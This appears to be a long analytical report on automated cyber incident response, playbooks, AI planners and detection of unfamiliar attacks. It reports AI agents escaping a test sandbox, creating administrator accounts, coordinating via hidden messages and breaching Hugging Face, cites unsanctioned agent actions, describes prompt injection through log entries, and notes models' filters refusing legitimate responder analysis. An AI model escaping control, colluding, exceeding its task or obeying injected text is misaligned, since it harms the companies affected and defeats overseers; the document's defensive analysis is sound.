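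Success in such a test would still be limited evidence that an AI agent can handle unfamiliar threats. CAGE-2 has only about 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. An attacker who uses those actions in a new order is unfamiliar only in a narrow sense, because the programmers wrote every available move. The invented company's copying agent could appear in a simulator only if somebody had thought to include AI agents.

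Some methods keep learning after training. One of them, conjectural online learning, revises its beliefs about the network and the attacker during an incident. Huang and colleagues credit it with adapting naturally as a network changes, but object that it still chooses from a fixed list of actions.

### Deriving actions from goals

In network management, an intent is a goal that doesn't specify how to achieve it. "No customer record leaves the company except through the billing system" is an intent, whereas "disable account 14" is an action. In most earlier systems, a person writes the intent and software finds a way to carry it out. Huang and colleagues want software to also derive security intents from alerts, while people set the scoring rules that balance security against disruption.

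Their method uses two catalogues from MITRE, an American research organisation. ATT&CK lists attackers' techniques and D3FEND lists defensive ones. D3FEND links the two kinds of technique through the things both affect, such as files, accounts and network traffic.

Suppose malware on a server runs a script every few minutes to contact the attacker's control server, whose address keeps changing. The monitoring tool matches each alert to an ATT&CK technique. The software finds which files and connections the technique involves, then searches D3FEND for defences that act on them. It discards combinations that make no sense, such as "restoring" a connection that the attacker created. From the remaining options, a planner might choose to block the connection and then remove the script.

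A second program turns each intent into commands for whatever tools the company has and checks that the result lasts. If the attacker reopens the connection through a network switch he secretly controls, the program can block it again without waiting for a new decision. The method favours the least intrusive defence that should work. Since an attack technique may depend on several things, disrupting one can be enough to stop it.

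The evidence so far is a demonstration in which the researchers carried out the two intents on one infected component of a small test system and found that both worked. They did not evaluate the method's performance, so there are no baselines or failure rates. The attack was their own example of a known type.

The method also assumes that every alert matches one ATT&CK technique. It can therefore handle unexpected combinations of known techniques without a playbook for each one. But if no technique fits the copying of customer records, the search cannot start. If the method matches the alert to the wrong technique, it would plan a response suited to a different attack.

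### Rules that decide and a model that advises

In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a more cautious design for schools and universities. It combines fixed rules with a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and does not let the model decide how to respond.

| Decision or task | Who or what does it |
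|---|---|
| How serious the alert is | Fixed rules |
| Which playbook to use | Fixed rules |
| Background on this type of alert | A lookup in a library that people maintain |
| Explanation and advice | The language model |
| Whether to act on a medium-risk alert | An administrator |
| Carrying out the action | A separate program, after it rechecks the list of protected addresses |

If policy allows, the software can contain a high-risk threat without prior approval, and the model then writes its analysis afterwards. The software monitors low-risk activity. A checking program replaces any part of the model's answer that conflicts with the rules, and if the model fails to respond, the system continues without it.

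Huynh and colleagues ran ten artificial cases three times each. With only the rules and the library, all 30 results met every automatic check. With the model added, only 18 did. The checking program also had to correct something in every run, and the analysis took an average of 38 seconds longer. The researchers conclude that rules should be the default for alerts the rules already cover.

This is a fair conclusion about familiar alerts, but the test was unlikely to show where a model is useful. It checked whether the output followed rules written in advance, and it used a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones Hammar and colleagues used. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a model might help with unfamiliar alerts, but they leave that for future work.

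The design's main safeguard also makes the design less useful against unfamiliar threats. If the rules mistook the invented company's backup job for a high-risk attack, the model could explain the mistake only after the software had acted. The model could help an analyst understand the copied records but could not choose a response.

### Cyber Shield and the authority of system owners

The UK government hopes to go further with Cyber Shield's AI agents. The director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, announced Cyber Shield in May 2026. *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (The Independent, 2026) reported hopes that it would be running within five years. In October, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI cyber defence would receive £130 million.

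According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC expects attackers to launch fully autonomous attacks soon, from first break-in to final damage, which would leave defenders fewer chances to respond. The NCSC plans "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks. At first, the agents would find vulnerabilities and threats and then fix problems automatically. Later, they would also detect and contain breaches.

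System owners are supposed to keep authority over the agents. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes a plan for AI that owners can authorise to make significant changes in real time, with each organisation controlling its agents. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention, but would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators.

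An owner could meet this condition by approving every change, by approving a class of small changes once, or by switching on an agent and letting it plan. These options would give very different protection against mistakes. If regulators are also involved, they might want a hospital to disconnect a system that the hospital wants to keep running.

Parts of the plan need no new reasoning. One is nationwide automatic blocking of websites and networks already known to be malicious, which is approval by threat category on a larger scale. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, who supports the plan, told Professional Security that autonomy is most useful for jobs such as sorting alerts, connecting evidence and intervening early. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies advanced AI, also includes automated response among three ways defenders could use AI. The list appears in *Harnessing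 frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces AISI's joint work with the NCSC.

### Invented facts

A planner might report that the copied records went to a criminal's server when they went to the company's own archive. Software that acted on this report could cut off the archive needlessly. The checks that Hammar and colleagues use make this error less likely, but these checks depend largely on the model's own predictions, which are least reliable when the attack is unfamiliar.

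Supporters can answer that people also guess wrongly in the middle of the night, and that a planner only has to do better than the alternatives. That standard is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a planner meets it for new kinds of attack. The general-purpose models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes. A company could reduce the risk now by requiring the planner to cite a log entry for each claim and having ordinary software confirm that the entry exists. This check would catch invented entries but would miss false conclusions drawn from real ones.

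### Hostile text in the logs

Attackers can insert text into logs. An intruder might try to log in with a username worded like a note from the IT department, saying that the export of customer records is an approved migration. The login fails, but the system records the username, and a language model that later processes the log may treat the note as true or follow instructions hidden in it.

Hammar and colleagues put the logs in the same prompt as the model's instructions and tell the model to base its action on them. They tested the planner on recorded attacks, not on logs written to mislead a language model. Their consistency check would give little protection against such logs, because one false entry could mislead the model about all three candidate actions in the same way. The candidates would then be consistent, and the planner would go ahead.

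A better defence is to limit what a misled model can do. In Huynh and colleagues' design, the model can't change the playbook or start an action, though its advice could still mislead an administrator. The company could also give the planner only facts whose wording an intruder can't control, such as how many records left the company's systems and through which tool. But the planner would then lose some of the written evidence that a language model is useful for reading.

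### Actions beyond the assigned task

An AI agent may also understand the situation and still do something that could serve its goal but that nobody authorised. An agent told to stop the copying might reset every employee's password, which the company would not have approved, or break into the outside server to delete the copies, which would probably be illegal.

In August 2026 AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This shows that agents can exceed their task in practice, and a defensive agent may have unusually wide access to a company's systems. AISI did not test defensive agents, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a response planner would exceed its task.

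The usual reply is to restrict the planning agent's permissions according to the damage each action can do. But the planner could then carry out only responses made up of small, approved actions. In the invented company, it could suspend the copying agent's account, check whether the copying stopped, and look for a second account if it had not. For anything larger, it would have to send its plan to an analyst.

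## How threats fall outside the categories, and how often

A company needs a planner, or some other fallback, only for threats that its approved playbooks don't cover. If such a threat turns up once in ten years, phoning an analyst may be enough, but if one incident in five involves one, the fallback matters about as much as the playbooks do. Published figures mostly cover how attackers get in, so they are only indirect evidence of how often threats fall outside the playbooks.

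### Five ways to escape a playbook

An attacker can use a technique that the playbook's author never considered. The invented company's ransomware rule triggers when a machine rewrites hundreds of files a minute. An extortionist could alter delivery addresses in the order database, a few at a time, and demand money for a list of the changes. The company would be in much the same trouble as with ransomware, but the rule would never trigger.

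An attack can use a new technique and still fit a category. If an intruder gets in through an unknown software flaw and then plants ordinary ransomware on a laptop, the rule works as usual because it reacts to what the malware does to files, however the malware arrived.

Known techniques can also defeat a playbook when an intruder combines them. A company may have a sound response to ransomware and another to deleted backups, but none for the two together. After the software isolates a laptop infected with ransomware, the help desk normally wipes it and restores the files from a backup. If the intruder deleted the backups the night before, wiping the laptop destroys the only remaining copies of the files, which a specialist might have been able to decrypt.

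The AI agent that copied customer records is a new kind of actor. A typical playbook for stolen accounts is written for cases where an outsider has an employee's password, so it calls for resetting the password and phoning the employee. Nobody can phone the agent, and if it misread its task, resetting the password won't stop it, because the company will give it the new one and it will carry on copying.

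A familiar attack can be too fast or too large for the planned response. For example, a company's playbook for password guessing might lock the account and ask the help desk to call its owner. This works well for three accounts, but if an attacker's software triggers the playbook for 1,500 accounts in one evening and each call takes five minutes, the help desk has 125 hours of calls to make. The NCSC warned of this sort of problem in November 2026, saying that attacks by AI agents could overwhelm organisations through their "volume, intensity and duration", as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

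Finally, a change within the company can make its playbook wrong, even if attackers do nothing new. For example, its employees might move their files from their laptops to an online storage service. Ransomware that has taken over an employee's login to that service can then keep encrypting files from another computer after the playbook isolates her laptop. The log would still record a success because the isolation worked.

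No playbook matches the altered addresses or the copied records. In the other three examples, a playbook runs exactly as the managers approved it. A company that measured its gaps by counting unmatched alerts would therefore miss more than half of these cases.

### Why nobody can list every case

Writing more playbooks can't cover every attack, because known techniques combine in too many ways. If an attack is a sequence of four different techniques chosen from ten, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7, or 5,040, possible attacks. An engineer who wrote one playbook every working day would need about 20 years to cover them. An eleventh technique would raise the total to 7,920 and add another 11 years of work. Real attackers can also repeat a technique or use more than four.

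W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), put this kind of problem in general form in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety concerns a controller that has to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it about. In the simplest version, no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Then

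number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 5,040 attacks and 12 playbooks, the company would end up with at least 420 different outcomes, most of which it presumably doesn't want. It would need 5,040 playbooks to reach the same good outcome every time.

But the condition in that simple version rarely holds in incident response. Isolating a laptop has much the same result whichever malicious program was running on it. If six of the ten techniques have to run on a laptop, only 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) of the 5,040 sequences avoid all six, so a single playbook for isolating laptops could interrupt the other 5,016, or 99.5%. Nuclear engineers relied on the same fact when they wrote procedures around a few safety functions.

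The 99.5% figure may overstate how much protection the playbook gives. In 144 of the sequences, the attacker finishes three steps elsewhere before touching a laptop, and by then isolation may be too late. The figure is also calculated as if all sequences were equally likely, but an attacker who knows about the playbook will prefer one of the 24 that avoid it. A few playbooks can therefore cover nearly all possible attacks, but how many actual attacks they cover depends on what attackers choose to do.

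### How playbooks fare in use

A playbook can also cover the right threat but be too vague to use. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, studied this at two organisations that had never used playbooks. Twelve employees each wrote two playbooks, one with guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one with a framework called Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense, which asks authors to consider which steps they could automate. Three outside experts judged about half of the playbooks not detailed enough for real use.

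The topics were password guessing and the misuse of valid credentials. The researchers point out that these familiar threats are in some sense a best case, so playbook authors would probably do worse with a threat they had never seen.

One of the organisations then adopted the highest-scoring playbooks, and the researchers ran three unannounced exercises there. Only five people took part. Experienced technicians used the playbooks successfully, but the one novice struggled. After a redesign of the playbooks and the procedures around them, novices did better in the third exercise. But one of the two novices had already taken part in the first two exercises, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

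These playbooks were instructions for people, and an experienced person can fill in a missing step from memory. A SOAR platform will run only the steps in the file, so vague playbooks are likely to be a bigger problem for automation than they were for the technicians.

The study also shows that a threat can fall outside the categories simply because nobody has written a playbook for it. Leaders at both organisations considered the two threats likely and severe, and nothing about the attacks was new, yet neither organisation had a standard procedure for them.

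Many businesses probably have no automated playbooks. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that only 25% of businesses in a UK government survey for 2025/26 had a formal incident response plan, and a plan need not contain any automated playbooks. Large security teams are better prepared. Stevens and colleagues cite another survey, in which 140 of 200 security operations workers said they used playbooks.

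Even a clear category may not settle the right action. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026) surveys the literature on tools that could help police officers in the first hour after a cyberattack, before a specialist arrives. It finds that some published advice for ransomware is to shut the machine down at once, while other advice is to disconnect it from the network first. Shutting it down may stop the malware from spreading, but it can also erase decryption keys that exist only in memory. An officer who correctly identifies ransomware could therefore follow one official checklist and destroy data that should be preserved according to another.

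Sleeba and Nath argue that fixed checklists often fail when a scene is confusing, and that a language model that looks up reference documents is a relatively workable compromise. They also warn that such a model may confidently give wrong advice. They base their case against checklists on earlier research and well-known failures, and did not measure how often officers using a checklist make mistakes.

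### What the incident figures show

The best recent figures come from the NCSC's annual report, which covers the year to August 2026. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways:

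- the attacker exploited an application that faces the public
- the attacker used phishing
- the attacker misused a valid account
- the attacker exploited a remote service, such as one that lets staff work from home

AI has not changed this much so far. The NCSC saw attackers use AI but never saw it make a new kind of attack possible, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary by techUK, a trade association for technology firms. According to the NCSC's November advice on AI agents, attackers had been using autonomous tools since September to break into organisations and disrupt their work, but they relied on simple weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords. The main change was speed. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

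This is fairly good evidence that new techniques are rare among the attacks the NCSC hears about, and that familiar attacks carried out unusually fast are becoming more common. A company looking for gaps in its playbooks would probably learn more by testing them against 1,500 accounts at once than by imagining a new kind of malware.

The figures have two weaknesses as a measure of out-of-category threats. The NCSC can count only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and people notice familiar attacks more easily. The other 12% of incidents at large organisations can also include familiar ones, such as an employee plugging in an infected memory stick, which security teams have dealt with for decades.

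A company's own records are likely to contain too few incidents to show how often threats fall outside the categories. Stevens and colleagues report that their two organisations had three security incidents between them in a year, apart from unexpected outages. Even if all three had matched a playbook, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true out-of-category rate would be 63%. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 matching incidents in a row, or almost 20 years at three a year.

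### After the way in

An entry route describes only the first step of an attack. An intruder might steal an employee's password, log in to the program that controls the company's AI agent, and tell the agent to copy customer records. The NCSC would presumably count this as misuse of a valid account, one of its four common routes. The company's stolen-account playbook would reset the employee's password, but the agent would keep copying the records.

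How much this matters depends on how many steps the playbooks have to match. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the company has an 88% chance of having a playbook for each. If it needs playbooks for all four, the chance that it has them is 0.88⁴, or about 60%. If responding to any one step would stop the attack, the chance that it has a playbook for at least one is 1 − 0.12⁴, or more than 99.9%.

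Both results assume that the steps are independent, and they may well not be, since an attacker who can surprise the company once can probably do it again. Even with that assumption, the same 88% is consistent with playbooks that fail in two attacks out of five and with playbooks that almost never fail. The NCSC's figure covers only entry routes, so to narrow the range, somebody would have to go through past incidents step by step and record the steps at which an approved response would have worked.

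### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face and the company responsible both published accounts of how they responded, but neither company says whether it had a playbook for such an event.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's live production systems.

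Earlier attackers had used AI for single jobs such as writing code or phishing emails. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face believes an autonomous agent system carried out the whole intrusion.

The table follows the response, based on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What set off the response | What people then did |
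|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Responders found an intrusion, took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals | Hugging Face revoked credentials, rebuilt machines and closed the flaws |
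| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity linked to the same service | Responders stopped the test, then blocked it from running at all |

Software raised the alerts, and OpenAI's network controls blocked some of the agents' attempts to reach the internet. But OpenAI attributes the containment steps to its responders, and Hugging Face doesn't say which of its steps were automatic. The case therefore shows how people handled an incident unlike anything they had prepared for, but it can't show an automated playbook failing.

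OpenAI has not explained in detail why its on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. They had correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test, and plausibly thought it was innocent because such tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity. But knowing the source did not tell them whether the agents were still within the limits of the test, and the agents had in fact obtained administrator access to the internal service the day before.

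Advocates of human review could fairly say that the staff lacked information, but people still investigated this particular alert and made the wrong decision about it. The responders had the opposite problem from the invented company, whose harmless backup job looked like an attack.

On 5 July the responders treated the incident as a compromised server, a familiar category, and took sensible steps for it. They preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt service online early the next morning. Less than two days later the agents had reached the internet again. Removing an ordinary intruder and closing the security hole may be enough, but this intrusion came from OpenAI's own tests, which OpenAI started again.

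OpenAI already had some of the information it needed. The agents had been leaving messages for one another on the internal service since May, using credentials OpenAI had given them. An internal team had seen some of this in late May, and so had the responders who investigated the June alert. Yet OpenAI says the message board was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders were in effect dealing with a faulty server, when the problem was a group of agents that could cooperate and share what they found.

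Finding the link to Hugging Face took longer still. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

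OpenAI could then act on the test and the models as well as the server. During the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported that every job involving that family of research models had been shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version that the shutdown had missed.

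### What was unfamiliar about it

The standard response seems to have suited the breach at Hugging Face, even though the attacker was unusual. When the company announced the breach, it did not know who had sent the AI agents or which model they ran on. It revoked credentials, rebuilt machines and closed the flaws, much as it might have done for a human intruder. Elastic, a security vendor, calls the attack's path familiar and says its detection rules already watch for such behaviour. Elastic sells those rules and wrote after the attack, so its account is weak evidence that they would have stopped the agents. The account does support the reply to Ashby that many different attacks call for the same few responses.

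However, the response was too slow. Over a weekend, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. All three of OpenAI's alerts also came on a Saturday or Sunday.

Hugging Face also ran into a problem that few playbooks would have anticipated. It wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. A playbook that called for sending the logs to the usual model would have stopped at that step. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of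 the usual days.

The agents' motive did not fit that of a typical attack either. OpenAI says they were trying to solve the test, and they looked for the answers in Hugging Face's data. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A threat category that required hostile intent would have excluded this incident. The definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues use would include it, because that definition depends on lawful authority rather than motive.

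Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises the company's monitoring and governance on the same grounds. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

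There is little independent evidence about those early decisions, and the account of who decided what comes from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and all three of OpenAI's alerts fell outside those dates.

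One incident can't show how common such cases are, but this one shows how they could go unnoticed in a statistic about entry routes. The agents got into Hugging Face using credentials exposed on the internet and flaws in a service that processed data from the public. An investigator using the NCSC's categories would probably record a misused account or an exploited public application, so this very unusual incident would be counted in the familiar 88%.

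OpenAI concludes that AI agents' behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It plans to add triggers based on what agents do, such as trying to cross a security boundary or coordinating with agents in other tests without permission. Each trigger would have a severity level and a set response, and OpenAI intends to decide in advance who may pause a test or isolate a system.

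With such triggers, nobody would first have to decide whether an event was an attack, a fault or a test, the question that seems to have misled the staff on 27 June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company was judging its own system and already knew what to look for. The new triggers are also a list, so an agent that did harm in a way nobody had listed would still match none of them.

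## Whether a system can tell that a threat fits no category

A company can't write a playbook for every threat, but it could configure its software to send an analyst any unfamiliar event. This fallback works only if the software can tell which events are unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier can't, because it has to assign every event to one of the categories it was trained on.

### A confident answer about an unfamiliar event

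Suppose the invented company buys a classifier that sorts events into three categories: ransomware, stolen accounts and denial of service. For each event, the classifier calculates one positive number per category, which measures how well the event matches that category. It then divides each number by the total of all three, so the results sum to one. Real ransomware might produce 24, 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the probability of ransomware 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96.

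An attack of an unknown kind might match all three categories a hundred times less well, with scores of 0.24, 0.006 and 0.004. The probability of ransomware is still 0.96, because dividing by the total removes the evidence that nothing matched well. The 0.96 means only that ransomware is by far the most likely of the three categories, if the event belongs to any of them.

A classifier can also abstain, which means declining to choose a category. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when it should do so in papers from 1957 and 1970. If a wrong action costs 1 and abstention costs d, acting costs an average of 1 minus the highest probability. The system should therefore act only when

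highest probability ≥ 1 − d

If d is 0.1, the loss from abstaining is a tenth of the loss from a wrong action, and the threshold is 0.9. The system acts on the unknown attack because the probability it assigns to ransomware, 0.96, is above the threshold. The expected loss is 0.04, but the attack isn't ransomware, so the actual loss is 1. The error comes from the probability, not from Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice.

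The obvious repair is to multiply the 0.96 by the probability that the event belongs to any known category. If that probability is 0.3, the result is 0.288, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so the system should abstain. It would act only if that probability were at least 0.9 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.94.

But the company now has to estimate the 0.3. Suppose 90% of the events that reach the classifier belong to known categories, and one in 1,000 of those looks like this event. If 21 in 1,000 unfamiliar events also look like it, the probability of a known category is

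(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.021) = 0.3

If only one in 10,000 unfamiliar events looks like this, the same calculation gives 0.99, and the system should act. The company can learn from past cases how often ransomware looks like this, but not how often unfamiliar attacks do, and the decision depends on that second number.

### Three ways to look for the unfamiliar

Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an event as belonging to none of its known categories. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods, including OpenMax, which starts with a neural network that already sorts events into known categories. OpenMax measures how far a new event lies from the average example of each category, as the network represents them, which is the kind of evidence that the division discarded. It then compares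 this with the distances of the training examples. An event that lies further out than nearly all of them is probably unknown.

Anomaly detection software needs no examples of attacks because it flags whatever departs from normal activity, as a SIEM platform does with its baseline. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses each event and tries to rebuild it. Because it is trained only on normal events, it should rebuild abnormal ones badly. Wilkie and colleagues consider such detectors unsuitable for practical use because they also flag new kinds of harmless activity. They would have flagged the company's new backup job, for example. An anomaly detector also can't distinguish a known attack from an unknown one, since both are abnormal. The company would need a classifier as well to choose between a playbook and an analyst.

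Wilkie and colleagues propose a method that also learns from known attacks but models only normal traffic, so it doesn't assume that new attacks resemble old ones. On the public dataset Lycos2017, they report an AUROC for unseen attacks 0.06 higher than that of earlier models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless event.

Drift detection looks for changes in data over time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that abrupt changes are the easiest to detect, while gradual ones need more sophisticated methods. *FARM* (2026) separates changes within a known malware family from the arrival of a new family. This distinction matters for playbooks because the ransomware playbook usually still applies to altered ransomware.

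*Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) tested drift detectors by leaving one malware family out of training at a time. It reports F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a detector misses new samples or flags old ones. The best method overall scored between 0.62 and 0.98 across eight families. Its three lowest scores came from the families with the fewest new samples, where a few false alarms lower F1 more. Threats that fit no category are likely to be rare too.

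### Why intrusion detection is harder than other tasks

Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. They wanted to explain why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of research. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble the examples it was trained on. A shop's software can recommend a book because thousands of customers with similar tastes bought it, but a new attack has no such examples.

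Sommer and Paxson also point to the consequences of errors. A bad book recommendation does almost no harm, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common. They also describe a "semantic gap" between unusual and harmful behaviour. Software can report that a server is behaving strangely, but somebody still has to work out what the behaviour means.

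Their advice, as a Stanford course summarises it, includes narrowing a system's scope and preferring classification to outlier detection. A company that followed it would get a better ransomware detector, but no better warning of an unfamiliar attack. According to Wilkie and colleagues, machine learning has since become the dominant approach in research on network intrusion detection, so the observation about its rarity is out of date, but the difficulty with new attacks remains.

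### What the theory rules out

In machine learning, the general name for this problem is out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when software can learn to do it at all. In their setting, the software trains only on examples of known categories, drawn independently from one source. It then meets a mixture of known and unfamiliar events, without knowing what share is unfamiliar. If that share is α, the average error is

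(1 − α) × error on known events + α × error on unfamiliar events

Learning succeeds if, as the number of examples grows, this error approaches the lowest that any rule available to the software could achieve. This must hold for every combination of known and unfamiliar events under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that a system can't learn to tell that a threat fits no category if every conceivable combination of known and unfamiliar activity is allowed, except for trivial software that has only one way to separate the two. This is because known and unfamiliar activity can overlap. Suppose clerks at the invented company often export 500 customer records in an afternoon, and a thief does the same. The best rule is to ignore such exports if clerks make nearly all of them, and to flag them if thieves make most of them. The training data contain only clerks' exports and are the same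 in both cases, so the system can't learn from them which rule to use.

Even without overlap, when no unfamiliar event looks exactly like a known one, standard neural networks can learn in general to tell the two apart only if the number of possible events is finite. Software could then, in principle, memorise every known event and treat everything else as unfamiliar. Computer logs have a finite number of possible values, but too many for this guarantee to be of much practical use.

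Systems can learn to recognise unfamiliar events only under narrower conditions. Fang and colleagues show that when developers have a limited set of known data, as they usually do, learning is possible if and only if a single rule can come close to the best result on the known events and on every kind of unfamiliar event that may accompany them. Under suitable conditions, learning is also possible when unfamiliar events clearly differ from known ones, but it may not be when the two are similar.

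Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, instead of one amount having to be enough for all. This suggests that no product will recognise every unfamiliar attack, but that a particular product may still do well against attacks that look very different from the company's normal activity. The company has to test how well the product detects them.

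### Tests on attacks left out of training

Researchers can't collect attacks that nobody has seen, so they usually leave a known one out of a detector's training and test the detector on it. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset with five days of network traffic. Zaro trained four detectors on harmless traffic and five families of attack, tested them on a sixth family, and repeated this until each of the six had been left out once. Zaro trained two anomaly detectors on harmless traffic alone. Every detector's threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of harmless traffic.

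| Detector | Known attacks found | Left-out attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees that vote) | 100% | 76% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 100% | 40% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 26% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 23% |
| Isolation forest (anomaly detector) | Not applicable | 11% |
| Autoencoder (anomaly detector) | Not applicable | 5% |

Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. The four trained detectors found every distributed denial-of-service attack when that type was left out of training, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which look similar. XGBoost found only 10% of port scans, in which an intruder checks which services a machine offers, and 4% of password-guessing attacks. The random forest found more than 80% of port scans in two runs but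 only about a quarter in the other three, though the runs differed only in their random samples and starting points.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also ten times the rate that produced about 1,000 false alerts a day at Axelsson's imaginary site. A stricter threshold would lower the rate but miss more attacks. When Zaro set the threshold on earlier traffic and tested it on later traffic, the rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

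AUROC can make the results look much better. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.95 for left-out port scans, even though it found only 10% of them. The scans looked stranger than most harmless traffic, but few looked stranger than the strangest 1% of it. A company therefore can't tell from the improvement that Wilkie and colleagues report how many more attacks it would catch.

Zaro also tried a simple form of open-set recognition, which flagged traffic if the likeliest category was an attack or if the model assigned low confidence to the harmless category. The random forest found 67% of left-out attacks this way, and XGBoost found 53%. Even these figures are too generous for a playbook system, because they count an unfamiliar attack as found if the model put it in the wrong attack category, which would trigger the wrong playbook.

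On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest found 83% of left-out attacks, XGBoost 71% and the convolutional network 29%. The detectors ranked in the same order as on the first dataset, but XGBoost's rate was 31 percentage points higher, so a company can't assume that a published rate will hold on its own network.

### How new the "unknown" attacks were

Some researchers create "unknown" attacks by altering known ones. Zaro tested this with changes that at most roughly doubled a typical measurement. All four trained detectors still found at least 91% of the altered attacks, but one of them, the transformer, found only 23% of attacks from left-out families. Altered attacks are therefore a poor substitute for new ones.

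Leaving out a whole family is a harder test, but it still differs from facing a new kind of attack. The left-out attacks came from the same network in the same week as the others, and the software recorded them with the same 82 measurements. A new kind of attack might not show up in any of those measurements. But a detector may recognise a familiar step in an attack that is new as a whole.

Malware that appeared after a detector was trained provides a more realistic test of novelty. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a model on three months of malware from the BODMAS dataset and tested it on the next eleven. Families missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of each month's malware. The model detected 70% to 96% of samples from these families as malicious, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. This is better than most of Zaro's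 results, perhaps because new malicious programs have more in common with old ones than a port scan has with password guessing. But the test did not measure whether the model could identify samples as new.

The false alarm rate also changed. Canale had set a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in one later month it flagged 0.62%. A company could watch for such a rise as a warning that its detector is going out of date, though the warning would come too late for the first new attack.

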